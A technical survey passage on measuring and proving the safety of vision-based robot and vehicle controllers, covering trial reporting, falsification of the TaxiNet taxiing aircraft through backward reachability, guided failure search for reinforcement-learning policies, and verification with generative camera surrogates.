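*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, describes a protocol from the Toyota Research Institute with 50 real and 200 simulated runs per policy, task and condition. The evaluators do not know which policy they are running, and the order is random. The institute warns that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise". The survey also finds that some much larger benchmarks give no confidence intervals. For a pursuit robot, a reader needs at least the following:

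- **The system.** The exact policy version, camera, detector, control rate and thresholds, with a new count after any change. The report should also say how many other policies the team tried and whether it chose this one before the counted trials began.
- **The conditions.** Where and when the trials took place, how the testers chose the starting positions, and what the robot could sense, including whether motion capture supplied the opponent's position.
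- **The evaders.** How many there were, how the testers recruited or trained them, what they knew about the robot, and how many chases each one ran. Sixty chases with three people are not sixty independent trials.
- **The outcomes.** A definition of failure written before the tests, the result of every trial in order, and an independent record of the distance between robot and person. Captures and collisions need separate counts.
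- **The calculation.** The planned number of trials or stopping rule, the confidence level, and the method behind each bound. Simulated results should appear separately, alongside the real result for every paired trial.

A trial report should also account for runs that someone stopped. Suppose a pursuit robot completes 17 of 20 chases safely and the operator stops the other three because the robot is getting too close. The upper bound on the failure rate is 16 per cent if the team leaves out those three runs and 34 per cent if it counts them as failures. A reader who knows only that the robot had "no collisions" can't calculate either bound.

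## Searching for situations in which the robot fails

An engineer who knows a robot's failure rate may still not know which situations cause the failures. *Falsification* is the search for such situations, usually in a simulator. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, defines it as showing that at least one starting state leads to a path that breaks a requirement. Because one example is enough, the search doesn't have to cover every state. It also needs fewer assumptions about the robot than a proof does, but finding no failures does not show that the robot is safe.

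The simplest method is to draw starting conditions at random and simulate a run, or *rollout*, from each. This works well when failures are common. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested an early version of TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera to steer a taxiing aircraft. They varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day, and simulated more than 4,000 runs of 30 seconds. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there. It did so in 55.2 per cent of runs, and in 9.1 per cent it left the runway.

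There were enough failures for the researchers to find several causes by plotting the results against each condition. The system did badly in dim early-morning light and where another runway crossed its own. It was also erratic on clear afternoons, but not when they switched off the aircraft's shadow in the simulator. When they reran the failures with the true position and heading in place of the vision network's estimates, the aircraft met the requirement every time, so the vision network had caused all of these failures.

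Random rollouts often miss rare failures. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) describes a TaxiNet failure that random search found only once every 145 simulations on average, so a test with 100 random starts has about a 50% chance of missing it.

### The taxiing aircraft and its steering law

Chakraborty and Bansal avoided this problem by working backward from the edge of the runway. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) extended the method to several times of day and cloud conditions. In both studies, a simulated Cessna 208B taxis at a constant 5 metres per second, and the X-Plane flight simulator renders the view from a camera on its right wing. A vision network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline,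 $p$, and its heading relative to the centreline, $\theta$.

Engineers trained this network by supervised learning on images labelled with the true values and wrote the steering law by hand, so TaxiNet involves no reinforcement learning. But the search method doesn't depend on how a policy was trained, because it uses only the command the policy gives in each state.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, who proved safety properties of the same aircraft with a model of its camera, give the steering angle $\phi$ and the resulting motion as

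$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta, \qquad \dot\theta = \frac{v}{L}\tan\phi, \qquad \dot p = v\sin\theta.$$

The hats mark the network's estimates, with $\hat p$ in metres and $\hat\theta$ in degrees. The speed $v$ is 5 metres per second and the distance $L$ between the front and back wheels is 5 metres, so $v/L$ is 1 per second. The two later papers leave this factor out and write the turning rate as $\tan(-0.74\hat p - 0.44\hat\theta)$, in radians per second. The expression in brackets must still be in degrees, because in radians the tangent would become infinite 2.1 metres from the centreline, even with the aircraft pointing straight ahead.

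If the aircraft is 5 metres to one side of the centreline and parallel to it, correct estimates give a steering angle $\phi$ of −3.7 degrees, and the aircraft turns towards the centreline at about 3.7 degrees per second. If the network instead estimates that the aircraft is on the centreline, $\phi$ is zero and the aircraft stays 5 metres off. If the network mistakes a line farther out for the centreline, the same law turns the aircraft towards the edge.

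### Working backward from the edge

The calculation starts with a *signed distance* to the failure set, which for this runway contains all states at least 10 metres from the centreline:

$$l(s) = 10 - |p|.$$

This number is positive on the runway, zero at the edge and negative beyond it. Next, follow the aircraft's path for a fixed time $T$, here 10 seconds, and take the smallest signed distance along the way. If the aircraft drifts out to 8 metres and comes back, the minimum is 2. If it reaches 11 metres, the minimum is −1, even if it later returns to the runway. The *value function* gives this minimum for every starting state $s$ and starting time $t$:

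$$V(s,t) = \min_{\tau\in[t,T]} l\big(s(\tau)\big),$$

where $s(\tau)$ is the state that the aircraft has reached by time $\tau$ under its policy. The states with $V(s,0) \le 0$ are exactly those from which the aircraft leaves the runway within 10 seconds. They form the *backward reachable set*, which the researchers call a backward reachable tube because it covers failures at any moment up to $T$.

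Computing $V$ does not require simulating every path from start to finish. At the final moment no time remains, so $V(s,T) = l(s)$. One short step $\delta$ earlier,

$$V(s,t) = \min\big\{\,l(s),\ V(s', t+\delta)\,\big\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$. A state 7 metres from the centreline has a signed distance of 3, but if its command leads to a state with value −0.5, its own value is also −0.5. The calculation continues back to time zero, and each state reuses the result for the next one. For very short steps the rule becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi equation:

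$$\min\Big\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \nabla V\cdot f\big(s,\hat\pi(s)\big),\ \ l(s)-V\Big\} = 0.$$

Here $f$ is the rate at which the state changes and $\hat\pi(s)$ is the command in state $s$. The first term is zero where the closest approach to the edge is still to come, and the second is zero where it is happening now. The equation for the worst-case chase belongs to the same family, but this one has no opponent and the policy is already fixed.

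### From images to a few physical variables

To solve this equation, one needs the command in each state, which depends on an image that has no formula. But a simulator can produce the image for any chosen state. The researchers therefore placed the simulated aircraft in a state, rendered one image, ran it through the vision network and the steering law, and recorded the resulting command. In the notation for the closed loop, this gives

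$$\hat\pi(s,\xi) = \pi\big(h(s,\xi)\big),$$

where $h$ is the camera and $\xi$ the time of day and cloud cover. An image of 360 by 200 pixels contains 216,000 colour values, and most combinations of such values look nothing like a runway. The search covers only the sideways distance, the distance along the runway, the heading and the two visual conditions.

Chakraborty and Bansal used a grid with 101 values of each physical variable, or about a million states, and repeated the calculation for day and night. Chakraborty and colleagues replaced the grid with a neural network that takes the state, the visual conditions and the time, and outputs an approximate $V$. They trained it with DeepReach, a method that penalises the network for violating the Hamilton-Jacobi equation and for differing from $l$ at the final time. The states and conditions for which the network's output is at most zero form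 a *neural reachable tube*. They trained a separate value network for each of five runways because training became unstable with a single network for all five.

### A misleading marking

Some failures would happen even with perfect vision, since an aircraft that starts very near the edge may be unable to turn in time. To identify these, Chakraborty and Bansal repeated the calculation with perfect estimates of position and heading. The backward reachable set became smaller, and the vision network accounts for the difference between the two sets. With the network's estimates, there were more failures to the right of the centreline, because the camera is on the right wing and captures less of the runway from there.

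In the morning, the set was unusually large for starts on the right about 110 metres down the runway. When the researchers simulated a run from one of these states, the network treated a clearly visible marking painted at the side of the runway as the centreline. Its estimate of the sideways distance was therefore wrong, and the steering law turned the aircraft towards the marking and eventually off the runway. When the researchers covered the marking in the image with a patch of runway colour, the aircraft completed its run from the same start.

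It also stayed on the runway at night, although vision systems usually do worse in the dark. The darkness hid the marking that had misled the network. To check this explanation, the researchers blended the morning version of the marking into the night image at different strengths and left the rest of the image unchanged. The error in the estimated distance fell as the marking got darker. This is good evidence that the marking caused the error, though it comes from a single state.

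Darkness caused other failures. When the aircraft started near the left edge, about 190 metres down the runway, it completed its run in the morning but left the runway at night because the centreline was too dark for the network to locate. Comparing only the overall failure rates for morning and night would not reveal that the dangerous starting positions differed between the two.

Overcast skies and the aircraft's evening shadow had little effect on the set. The shadow had been a major cause of failure in the version that Fremont and colleagues tested, so the failures found in one version don't reliably predict those in another.

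Chakraborty and colleagues found states where the network made a large error but the aircraft recovered, and others where a small error led the aircraft off the runway. Searching only for images that the network misreads badly would therefore have produced different results.

The failures a search finds are useful for retraining. When Chakraborty and colleagues added failure images to the training data, the unsafe region shrank by about 20 per cent, but on another runway performance from some starting positions got worse. They also used the failures to train a detector that triggers a fallback controller during operation. Fremont and colleagues retrained their version on an equal number of new images from a wide range of conditions. The share of runs that left the runway fell from 9.1 to 3.9 per cent, and to 0.6 per cent when they spread the conditions more evenly. Neither retrained version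 handled the runway intersection well until they added more images of it.

### What the search costs and what it leaves out

The neural reachable tube took about 15 hours to compute, most of which went to rendering about a million images and running the vision network on them. Training the value network took two hours. Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that simulating a full path from each of a million starts, at six seconds per path, would take about 70 days. Simulation is slower because it requires a new image at every step of every path, while the backward calculation requires only one for each sampled state.

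The method's advantage is somewhat smaller than the comparison with exhaustive rollouts suggests. The older grid method would have taken about 19 hours for the same task, so most of the saving comes from working backward rather than from the neural network. At six seconds per run, random search would produce the marking failure after about 15 minutes on average. But a tester would then have to recognise it among many ordinary failures near the edge, whereas it showed up as a bulge in the backward reachable set.

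The value function is also learned, so a start with a positive value may still be unsafe. A tester can confirm a reported failure with one rollout, but checking the states reported as safe requires running the policy from a sample of them. An upper bound of 1 per cent on their failure rate requires 299 runs without a failure. At six seconds each, these runs would take half an hour, compared with the 15 hours already spent.

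Even an exact value function would not close the gap between simulation and reality, because the images for both training the vision network and searching for failures came from the X-Plane simulator. Chakraborty and colleagues list the need for a highly accurate simulator as a main limitation.

The search also covers only the conditions its designers chose. They considered 10 seconds of taxiing from starts within a 150-metre stretch of each runway, at three times of day and under two kinds of sky. They did not vary the rain or the aircraft's speed. The intersection Fremont and colleagues identified was about 1,450 metres down the runway, so a search confined to between 100 and 250 metres would have missed it.

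### What a chase would add

TaxiNet is a convenient case because a single image determines the command. For the pursuit robot of Bajcsy and colleagues, the state would have to include the positions and movements of the robot and the person, the filter's estimate and uncertainty, and the contents of the network's memory. The images would also depend on the surroundings, the lighting and the person's clothes.

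Computation time grows rapidly with the number of state variables. Chakraborty and Bansal also analysed a wheeled robot that drove through simulated offices using a colour camera. The robot's state had five numbers, and the grid had about 24 million points. The calculation took 6.5 days, six of them for rendering images and running the vision network. They estimated, from only ten timed runs, that rollouts would have taken about 11,000 days. Adding an evader would require three more numbers, two for its relative position and one for its heading. With 21 grid values for each, the six days of rendering and running the network would become about 150 years. A learned value function avoids the full grid but still needs enough images to cover the evader's possible positions.

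The evader also makes choices. To allow for every choice, the calculation would have to assume the evader's most dangerous command $u^{\text{e}}$ at each moment:

$$\min\Big\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min_{u^{\text{e}}} \nabla V\cdot f\big(s,\hat\pi(s),u^{\text{e}}\big),\ \ l(s)-V\Big\} = 0.$$

Assuming that the person moves in the worst possible way is too pessimistic to be useful if every contact between robot and person counts as a failure. A person can run into a stationary robot, so nearly every test that starts with the two close together would count as a failure. The tester could limit how the person moves, or count a contact as a failure only if the robot is travelling above a certain speed. A search for cases where the robot loses the person for more than five seconds would need a timer in the state.

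A more practical approach is to describe each chase by a few settings, such as the starting positions, the evader's speed, the times and directions of its turns, and the lighting. The tester then searches these settings for failures by running complete rollouts. This does not produce a map of unsafe states, but the tester doesn't have to list the contents of the policy's memory, because the simulator carries that memory from step to step.

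### Guided search for reinforcement-learning policies

Testers can find more failures per rollout by using records from reinforcement learning training. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, trained a classifier on the settings and outcome of every training episode. Their tool, Indago, changes the settings to raise the predicted chance of failure and simulates only those with the highest predictions. On a parking car, a walking humanoid and a self-driving car, it found 50 per cent more failures than an earlier method that ranked randomly generated settings. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) uses knowledge of the task to choose regions where failures are likely, and reports needing less than half the testing effort of random testing.

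Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, use the same training record to build a world model. For a new set of settings $c$, the model generates $K$ imagined episodes, including the policy's likely actions, and calculates a failure score:

$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_t q_{k,t}\,\hat y_{k,t}.$$

Here $q_{k,t}$ is the predicted probability that episode $k$ ends at step $t$, and $\hat y_{k,t}$ is the predicted probability that the episode is a failure if it ends then. Each search method then proposed 50 cases for the real simulator. The table shows how many failures were new, meaning they did not repeat a failure in the training record.

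| Simulated policy | Failure rate on recorded settings | New failures with DreamTest | New failures with best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking car | 1.4% | 14.5 | 11.2 |
| Walking humanoid | 6.6% | 21.5 | 17.6 |
| DonkeyCar, driving from camera images | 12.8% | 12.2 | 6.8 |

Fifty random DonkeyCar tracks would produce about six failures on average. DreamTest finds roughly twice as many, while its best rival finds hardly more than random testing would. For the parking car, 50 random settings would produce fewer than one failure on average, so guidance helps far more. On the humanoid, DreamTest's lead over its best rival was not statistically significant.

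The training record also goes out of date, because the policy changes as it learns. When Xu and colleagues reran recorded tracks with the finished DonkeyCar policy, 10 per cent of the outcomes changed, some from failure to success and others the reverse. In self-play the evader changes too, so records of old chases would probably become unreliable sooner.

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that disturbs the camera images, rewarding it for finding the most likely sequence of disturbances that makes the robot fail. Katz and colleagues note that this method found disturbances that steered a taxiing aircraft off the runway, but that its image noise does not represent changes such as skid marks or different lighting.

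A search that maximises failures may keep finding the same failure. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, made Indago search for varied failures as well as likely ones, and found up to 83 per cent more distinct failures on the self-driving car. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, saw the same repetition with robot arms that had learned by imitation. They varied 25 settings, including object positions, lighting and camera position, and favoured scenes that produced different activity inside the policy's network. Their method gives a scene no credit if all four trial runs fail, because they wanted some successes for retraining. A safety tester should remove that rule, since it discards the scenes where the robot does worst.

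Testers also need to know what the failures have in common. In *From Failures to Learnable Worlds*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose measurable explanations for failures and checked them against recorded runs. One of their policies had been trained by reinforcement learning to find objects in simulated homes. Target visibility best explained its failures. The policy's success rate was 28.5 percentage points higher on the third of tasks with the most visible targets than on the third with the least visible. Using this explanation, the researchers collected a set of hard target placements in 21,000 rollouts, compared with 42,000 for an undirected search. Retraining on such cases raised the success rate from 82.1 to 85.6 per cent, while the same amount of training on randomly chosen or generally hard cases barely changed it.

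A world model can guide a search only towards failures it can represent. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes simulators trained on 10,000 recorded examples that contained no falls. At most 0.2 per cent of the episodes these simulators generated ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes in a physics simulator. The DonkeyCar record is a better basis because it includes 663 failures. *StressDream* (2026) steers a video world model towards bad outcomes. It also predicts failure for some recorded runs that succeeded, though many of those runs involved risky behaviour.

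Another option is to edit real images from the robot's camera. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used a generative model to change the lighting, objects and other details in these images. It then measured how unusual the edited images were for the robot's policy, which had learned by imitation, and used this to predict how much performance would drop. This method avoids building a simulated scene, but it does not follow how a wrong command changes the images that come next.

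## Proving safety with a model of the camera

To prove that a robot is safe, a verifier has to account for every image the camera could deliver in every state. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of a car five metres ahead. The camera's image also depends on the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road, so the set of all possible images at that distance has no precise mathematical description. If a surrogate model of the camera generates the images instead, the set it can produce for that distance can be described precisely.

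An older approach starts from one image and lets every pixel vary by a small amount. This works for sensor noise, but a slight turn of the camera can change every pixel, as *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) points out. An allowance large enough to cover those changes would be too loose to prove anything useful.

### Passing a range through the networks

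In symbols, the surrogate is a function $g$, usually a network, that produces an image from the state $s$ and, in most designs, a few latents $z$ that stand for conditions such as the lighting. The command is then

$$u = \pi\big(g(s,z)\big),$$

which depends on a handful of numbers instead of thousands of pixels.

The verifier starts with a permitted range for each latent and a *cell*, a small rectangle of states, such as all distances from 20.4 to 21 metres combined with all speeds from 9.9 to 10.2 metres per second. It uses these to calculate a range for every pixel, then for the perception network's distance estimate, then for the braking command, and finally, using the physics, for the next state. Each range has to contain every value that could occur, but it may also contain values that couldn't. If none of the calculated states are in the failure set, the cell is safe. Otherwise the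 result is inconclusive, because the calculated states in the failure set may be ones that couldn't occur.

Much of the excess arises inside the networks. Suppose two neurons both pass on the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, and a third neuron subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but plain interval arithmetic treats the two inputs as unrelated and gives a range from −1 to 1. Verifiers reduce this excess by using straight-line bounds that still refer to the original inputs. A typical neuron outputs $\max(0,x)$, which turns negative totals into zero. If $x$ can lie anywhere between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $r$, then

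$$\alpha x \;\le\; \max(0,x) \;\le\; \frac{r\,(x-l)}{r-l}$$

for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and the software can tune $\alpha$ for each neuron to tighten the final result. If $x$ stays on one side of zero, the neuron is itself a straight line and adds no excess. Splitting a cell into smaller ones helps because more neurons then stay on one side.

In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) compared methods for bounding the safety margin on four simulated systems with camera-based policies. Plain intervals gave ranges 1.8 to 53 times as wide as linear bounds did. A still tighter linear method took 53 to 70 times as long, which is impractical when a proof needs thousands of such calculations.

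### One step of braking, then many

Take the simulated braking car again, travelling at exactly 10 metres per second, and suppose the verifier has worked out that the command lies between 0.4 and 0.8. The weaker command gives a deceleration of $2.53 + 5.40 \times 0.4 = 4.69$ metres per second squared, and the stronger one gives 6.85. After one step of 0.05 seconds,

$$10 - 0.05 \times 6.85 \;\le\; v_{\text{next}} \;\le\; 10 - 0.05 \times 4.69,$$

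so the speed lies between 9.66 and 9.77 metres per second. The table continues the calculation from an exactly known distance, with the same range of commands at every step.

| Steps | Time | Range of speeds (m/s) | Spread in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 9.66 to 9.77 | none |
| 5 | 0.25 s | 8.29 to 8.83 | 0.05 m |
| 10 | 0.5 s | 6.58 to 7.66 | 0.24 m |
| 20 | 1 s | 3.15 to 5.31 | 1.03 m |

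By these bounds, the car needs between 7.5 and 10.9 metres to stop. If it starts 9 metres from the obstacle, the calculation doesn't establish whether it collides. In a full analysis, the ranges usually widen faster because a wider range of distances produces more varied images, which lead to a wider range of commands.

Some of this widening is avoidable. A policy might brake at 0.8 at the near edge of a cell and at 0.4 at the far edge, but bounding distance and command separately also allows for a car at the near edge that brakes at 0.4. Cai and colleagues reduced this widening by treating the generator, the policy and the physics as one network, so that the bounds on the next state reflect which commands go with which distances.

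They also reduced an error that comes from rounding. Earlier work divided the states into a fixed grid and, after every step, replaced the calculated range with all the grid cells it touched. In the braking benchmark, a cell is 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. A car moving at 0.3 metres per second covers 1.5 centimetres in one step, but after rounding, the calculation allows it to be anywhere in the next cell, possibly still moving at 0.3 metres per second. Over many steps, this extends the calculated range of an almost stationary car across 60 metres of road to the obstacle. With rounding after every step, Cai and colleagues could not prove any cell safe. When they joined two steps into one larger network and rounded only afterwards, which they call *unrolling*, they proved 384 cells safe. With three steps they proved 2,669 safe, and with more than three the network became too large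 to analyse.

Lowering the control rate also left fewer cells undecided, because the car moves farther between roundings. The undecided share fell from 38.7 per cent at 20 commands per second to 7.4 per cent at 10 and 3.5 per cent at 5, although the car collided from slightly more cells at the lower rates. A low count of proved cells can therefore reflect the method of proof as much as the car.

### From the runway to the road

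Katz and colleagues introduced the generator in 2021 for the taxiing aircraft, a system that does not use reinforcement learning. They collected 10,000 images from a 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway and reduced each to 8 by 16 grey pixels. They used these images to train a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network generates images while a second learns to tell them from the originals. The generator's inputs were the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two latent variables meant to capture differences along the runway, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. The verification tools could not handle the generator's architecture, so the researchers trained a simpler network to imitate it.

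The researchers divided the states into 16,384 cells and bounded the steering angle in each. This proved that an aircraft starting anywhere between the runway's edges, with a reasonably small heading error, stays on the runway for every image the generator can produce. It settles near the middle within 16 seconds if its initial heading is within 10 degrees of the centreline. The latents originally ran from −1 to 1, but images near those limits often contained artefacts, so they narrowed the range to ±0.8 before the proof, which removed 36 per cent of the possible latent combinations.

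Cai and colleagues repeated the analysis with two-step unrolling, and the region in which the aircraft settles shrank from 661 cells to 240. This tighter result took about 3,955 hours of computing, compared with 51 for their one-step version.

They then introduced the emergency-braking benchmark, which uses the simulated car whose policy was trained by reinforcement learning. Their method left 3,868 of the 10,000 greyscale cells undecided and produced no result for the colour version at 20 commands per second.

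### The 2026 procedure

Akinwande and colleagues kept the greyscale GAN, which allows a direct comparison, and replaced the colour GAN with a *stochastic world model*, which here means an image generator whose latents are physical quantities. Its only latent is the sun's height above the horizon, from 0 to 90 degrees. The state determines the geometry of the scene, and the latent adjusts the brightness and contrast of the image and of the generator's internal features. A proof over this range covers a condition people can name, whereas a range of GAN latents corresponds to no particular light or weather. The proof also lets the sun's height change freely at every step. This is harder to verify than the steady sun of a real drive, but it includes that case.

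The model has just 28,591 parameters and took about half a minute to train on one GPU. It uses only operations that existing verifiers can bound, and it was never adjusted to suit the policy or the proof.

The procedure starts with the test that takes the least computation, simulating 5,000 random combinations of starting state and latents for each cell. If it confirms even one collision, it marks the cell as falsified. For the other cells, it calculates forward bounds step by step until either every car in the range has stopped or some car might have hit the obstacle. If the bounds are too loose, it tunes them and splits the cell, usually into at most 36 pieces, all of which have to pass. It handles any pieces still undecided by unrolling, which analyses several steps at once.

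The last stage works backward from the collision. The verifier calculates which states at an intermediate step could still lead to a collision in the time left, then checks whether any of them are in the forward range at that step. If none are, the piece is safe, even though a forward calculation to the end would have been too loose to prove it.

| Stage that decided the cell | Greyscale cells | Colour cells |
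|---|---|---|
| Falsified in simulation | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Proved by forward bounds | 2,208 | 305 |
| Proved after tuning and splitting | 551 | 156 |
| Proved by unrolling | 3 | 0 |
| Proved with backward bounds | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Undecided | 0 | 1,825 |
| Cost in GPU-hours | 1,043 | 550 |

The procedure settled every greyscale cell. The backward stage contributed most of the result. Unrolling, which had made the earlier proofs possible, contributed almost nothing, and the researchers do not yet know why. The 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had already proved took less than 10 GPU-hours, and nearly all the remaining time went to cells their method had not settled. The first 80 per cent of the cells took 160 GPU-hours and the last 20 per cent took about 880.

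If the costs follow the greyscale pattern, finishing the colour version would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

A falsified cell may contain safe states. For example, one cell covers distances from 14.4 to 15 metres and speeds from 15 to 15.3 metres per second. Under constant full braking, a car at 15 metres per second needs about 14.6 metres to stop, so it stops in time from 15 metres away. A car at 15.3 metres per second needs 15.1 metres, so it hits the obstacle from any distance in the cell. One such collision marks the whole cell as falsified, so the 3,464 falsified cells overstate the size of the unsafe region. Every state in a proved cell is safe with the surrogate, barring rounding errors. The bounds use 32-bit arithmetic, and the researchers do not claim that their software rules out every such error.

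The colour result also depends on replacing the car's perception network. The benchmark's original network contains *attention layers*, which compare different parts of an image with one another, and nobody has yet found efficient bounds for them. Akinwande and colleagues instead used a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. They measured how many cells they could prove in about 10 GPU-hours with each type of network.

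| Perception network | Parameters | Cells proved | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 m |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 m |
| Original, with attention | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.17 m |

Among networks of similar size and accuracy, using attention roughly halves the number of proofs. The original network is more than twice as accurate as the others but yields only a twelfth as many proofs as the convolutional one. A team that chose its perception network for ease of proof would therefore have a car that judges distance less accurately.

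### Other ways to represent what the camera sees

Geng and colleagues leave out latents, arguing that latents without physical meaning make a verifier account for images that the camera would never record. Their *deterministic world model* produces exactly one image for each state. They tested it on a braking car and three standard control exercises, such as balancing a pole on a cart. All four policies were trained by reinforcement learning to turn a 96 by 96 image directly into a command. In these tests, a GAN with two latents gave ranges for the safety margin 1.9 to 69 times as wide as the deterministic model did.

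However, the proof covers only one appearance of each state, so a car could be proven safe and still brake late at dusk. Adding a latent for the sun's height keeps some variation in appearance and mostly avoids the problem of meaningless ranges, but the proof then covers only the variation its designers thought to include.

The two groups also disagree about what a surrogate should reproduce. Geng and colleagues covered patches of each image to find the pixels that affect the policy's command, and gave those pixels more weight in training. They also penalised differences between the policy's commands for the generated and original images. This makes sense because an image affects the car only through the command, but it ties the surrogate to one policy. When they made the penalty very strong, the commands stayed accurate while the image error grew to between 2.8 and 10.8 times its original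 size. A surrogate trained that way could be a poor substitute for the camera if the policy is retrained.

Estornell and colleagues compute bounds on the camera image without a learned generator. They divide a simple scene into parts, such as a cart and its pole, and mark the pixels that belong to each. If the pole's angle lies between 5 and 8 degrees, the image must contain the pole rotated by some angle in that range, which gives bounds on every pixel. The method then combines the parts into a full image and passes the bounds through the policy. They applied it to policies trained by reinforcement learning on colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels, and obtained useful bounds for several steps ahead. The bounds loosened with every step and tended to be looser for larger images. The method also requires a scene that separates neatly into moving parts, and few street scenes meet that requirement.

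*Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, by Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, handles more complicated surroundings, using three-dimensional scenes made of coloured triangles, as in a computer game. The method calculates an *interval image* for a region of possible camera positions, giving each pixel a range of red, green and blue values. If a pixel shows a grey wall from one end of the region and blue sky from the other, its range includes both colours. A neural network turns each camera image into a direction, such as left or straight ahead, and the verifier follows every direction that the interval image allows. When a path seems to hit an object, the verifier traces the collision back to the starting positions that could cause it and checks those in smaller pieces to see whether the collision is possible.

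An earlier method divided space into regions from which the camera would record identical images, which was impractical for complex scenes. Interval images worked in scenes with tens of thousands of edges. Because the bounds come from the rendering process itself, they have no generator error. The modelled scene may still differ from the real place, for example if someone has moved something since it was modelled.

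Another option is to replace both the camera and the perception network with a table of error probabilities. *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) did this for Boeing's taxiing system, using 11,108 labelled images. When the aircraft pointed roughly straight ahead, the network classified its heading correctly in 67.5 per cent of images and reported a turn to one particular side in 30.4 per cent. A program then combined these probabilities with a simplified model of the aircraft and its controller to calculate the chance of leaving the taxiway. This took a fraction of a second, but calculating confidence intervals for more than four steps did not finish within two hours.

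The table comes directly from images, so it needs no generator, but it gives an average risk instead of a worst case. It also treats the errors at each step as independent. If a network misreads 10 per cent of images independently, the chance of five misreadings in a row is one in 100,000. But if a painted marking causes the misreading, as Chakraborty and Bansal found on their simulated runway, the same error can recur in image after image, and the true risk is far higher. None of the 2,101 images with a heading to one side was misread as a heading to the opposite side, so the table's entry for that error is zero, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

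Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, combine a worst case over images with a probability over starting states. They draw $N$ starting states at random and try to prove each one safe for all permitted latents. If they succeed for $m$ of them, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the chance that a new start is safe is at least

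$$\frac{m}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

With 2,000 starts and 95 per cent confidence, the second term is 3 percentage points, so the guarantee cannot exceed 97 per cent. The exact method used for ordinary trials would give 99.85 per cent if all 2,000 proofs succeeded.

The policy is also trained to be easier to verify. Training penalises policies whose calculated ranges spread towards the limits of safety. It begins with short time horizons, lengthens them gradually, and returns more often to the starting points that are hardest to verify. In three simulated tasks and one with a small physical car, this raised the proved probability of safety well above that of three earlier methods. The policy for a simulated drone used reinforcement learning and received images of 64 by 64 pixels, while those for the aircraft and the cars learned by imitation and received images of 8 by 16 pixels.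 A policy trained against a surrogate may come to rely on the surrogate's errors, so it needs separate trials with real images.

### Whether the proof holds for the camera

The main objection to all these proofs is that they cover the surrogate and not the camera. The objection is less serious the more closely the two agree. Akinwande and colleagues compared several surrogates with simulator images that their own models had not seen in training. They measured the typical error per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. The last column gives the number of pixels that would have to change from black to white to produce the same total squared error.

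| Surrogate | Error per pixel | Structural similarity | Equivalent pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway, GAN of Katz and colleagues | 0.041 | 0.849 | 0.2 of 128 |
| Runway, largest world model | 0.032 | 0.904 | 0.1 of 128 |
| Road, greyscale GAN | 0.186 | 0.449 | 36 of 1,024 |
| Road, greyscale world model | 0.167 | 0.713 | 28 of 1,024 |
| Road, colour GAN | 0.191 | 0.489 | 37 of 1,024 |
| Road, colour world model | 0.118 | 0.823 | 14 of 1,024 |

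The only braking proof without undecided cells uses the surrogate with the lowest structural similarity in the table. According to Akinwande and colleagues, the GANs reproduce the average brightness of the road scene but not its structure. The comparison may somewhat understate the quality of the road GANs, because their training data is unpublished and may contain different scenes. Even so, the greyscale result is better evidence about the verification method than about the car.

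The greyscale proof also allows very little variation, since each of the GAN's four latents must stay between −0.01 and 0.01. Cai and colleagues list the latents as draws from a standard normal distribution. If the generator was trained that way, only about four in a billion draws would have all four latents within those limits.

Katz and colleagues proposed one reply to the objection, which is to measure the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator can produce. This measurement exposed a faulty generator that left out large parts of the runway's centreline dashes. But it tests the generator only on images from its own training set, so it can't reveal conditions that the set lacks.

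Ma and colleagues go further and prove a theorem. It assumes that every real image lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of some image that the generator can produce for the same state. Under this assumption, a policy that is safe for every image within $\epsilon$ of a generated one is also safe with the real camera. The reasoning is sound, but the assumption must hold for every state and every kind of weather. The researchers tested it by searching for the latents that best reproduce held-out images and reporting the average error. A low average doesn't rule out errors above $\epsilon$ for some images.

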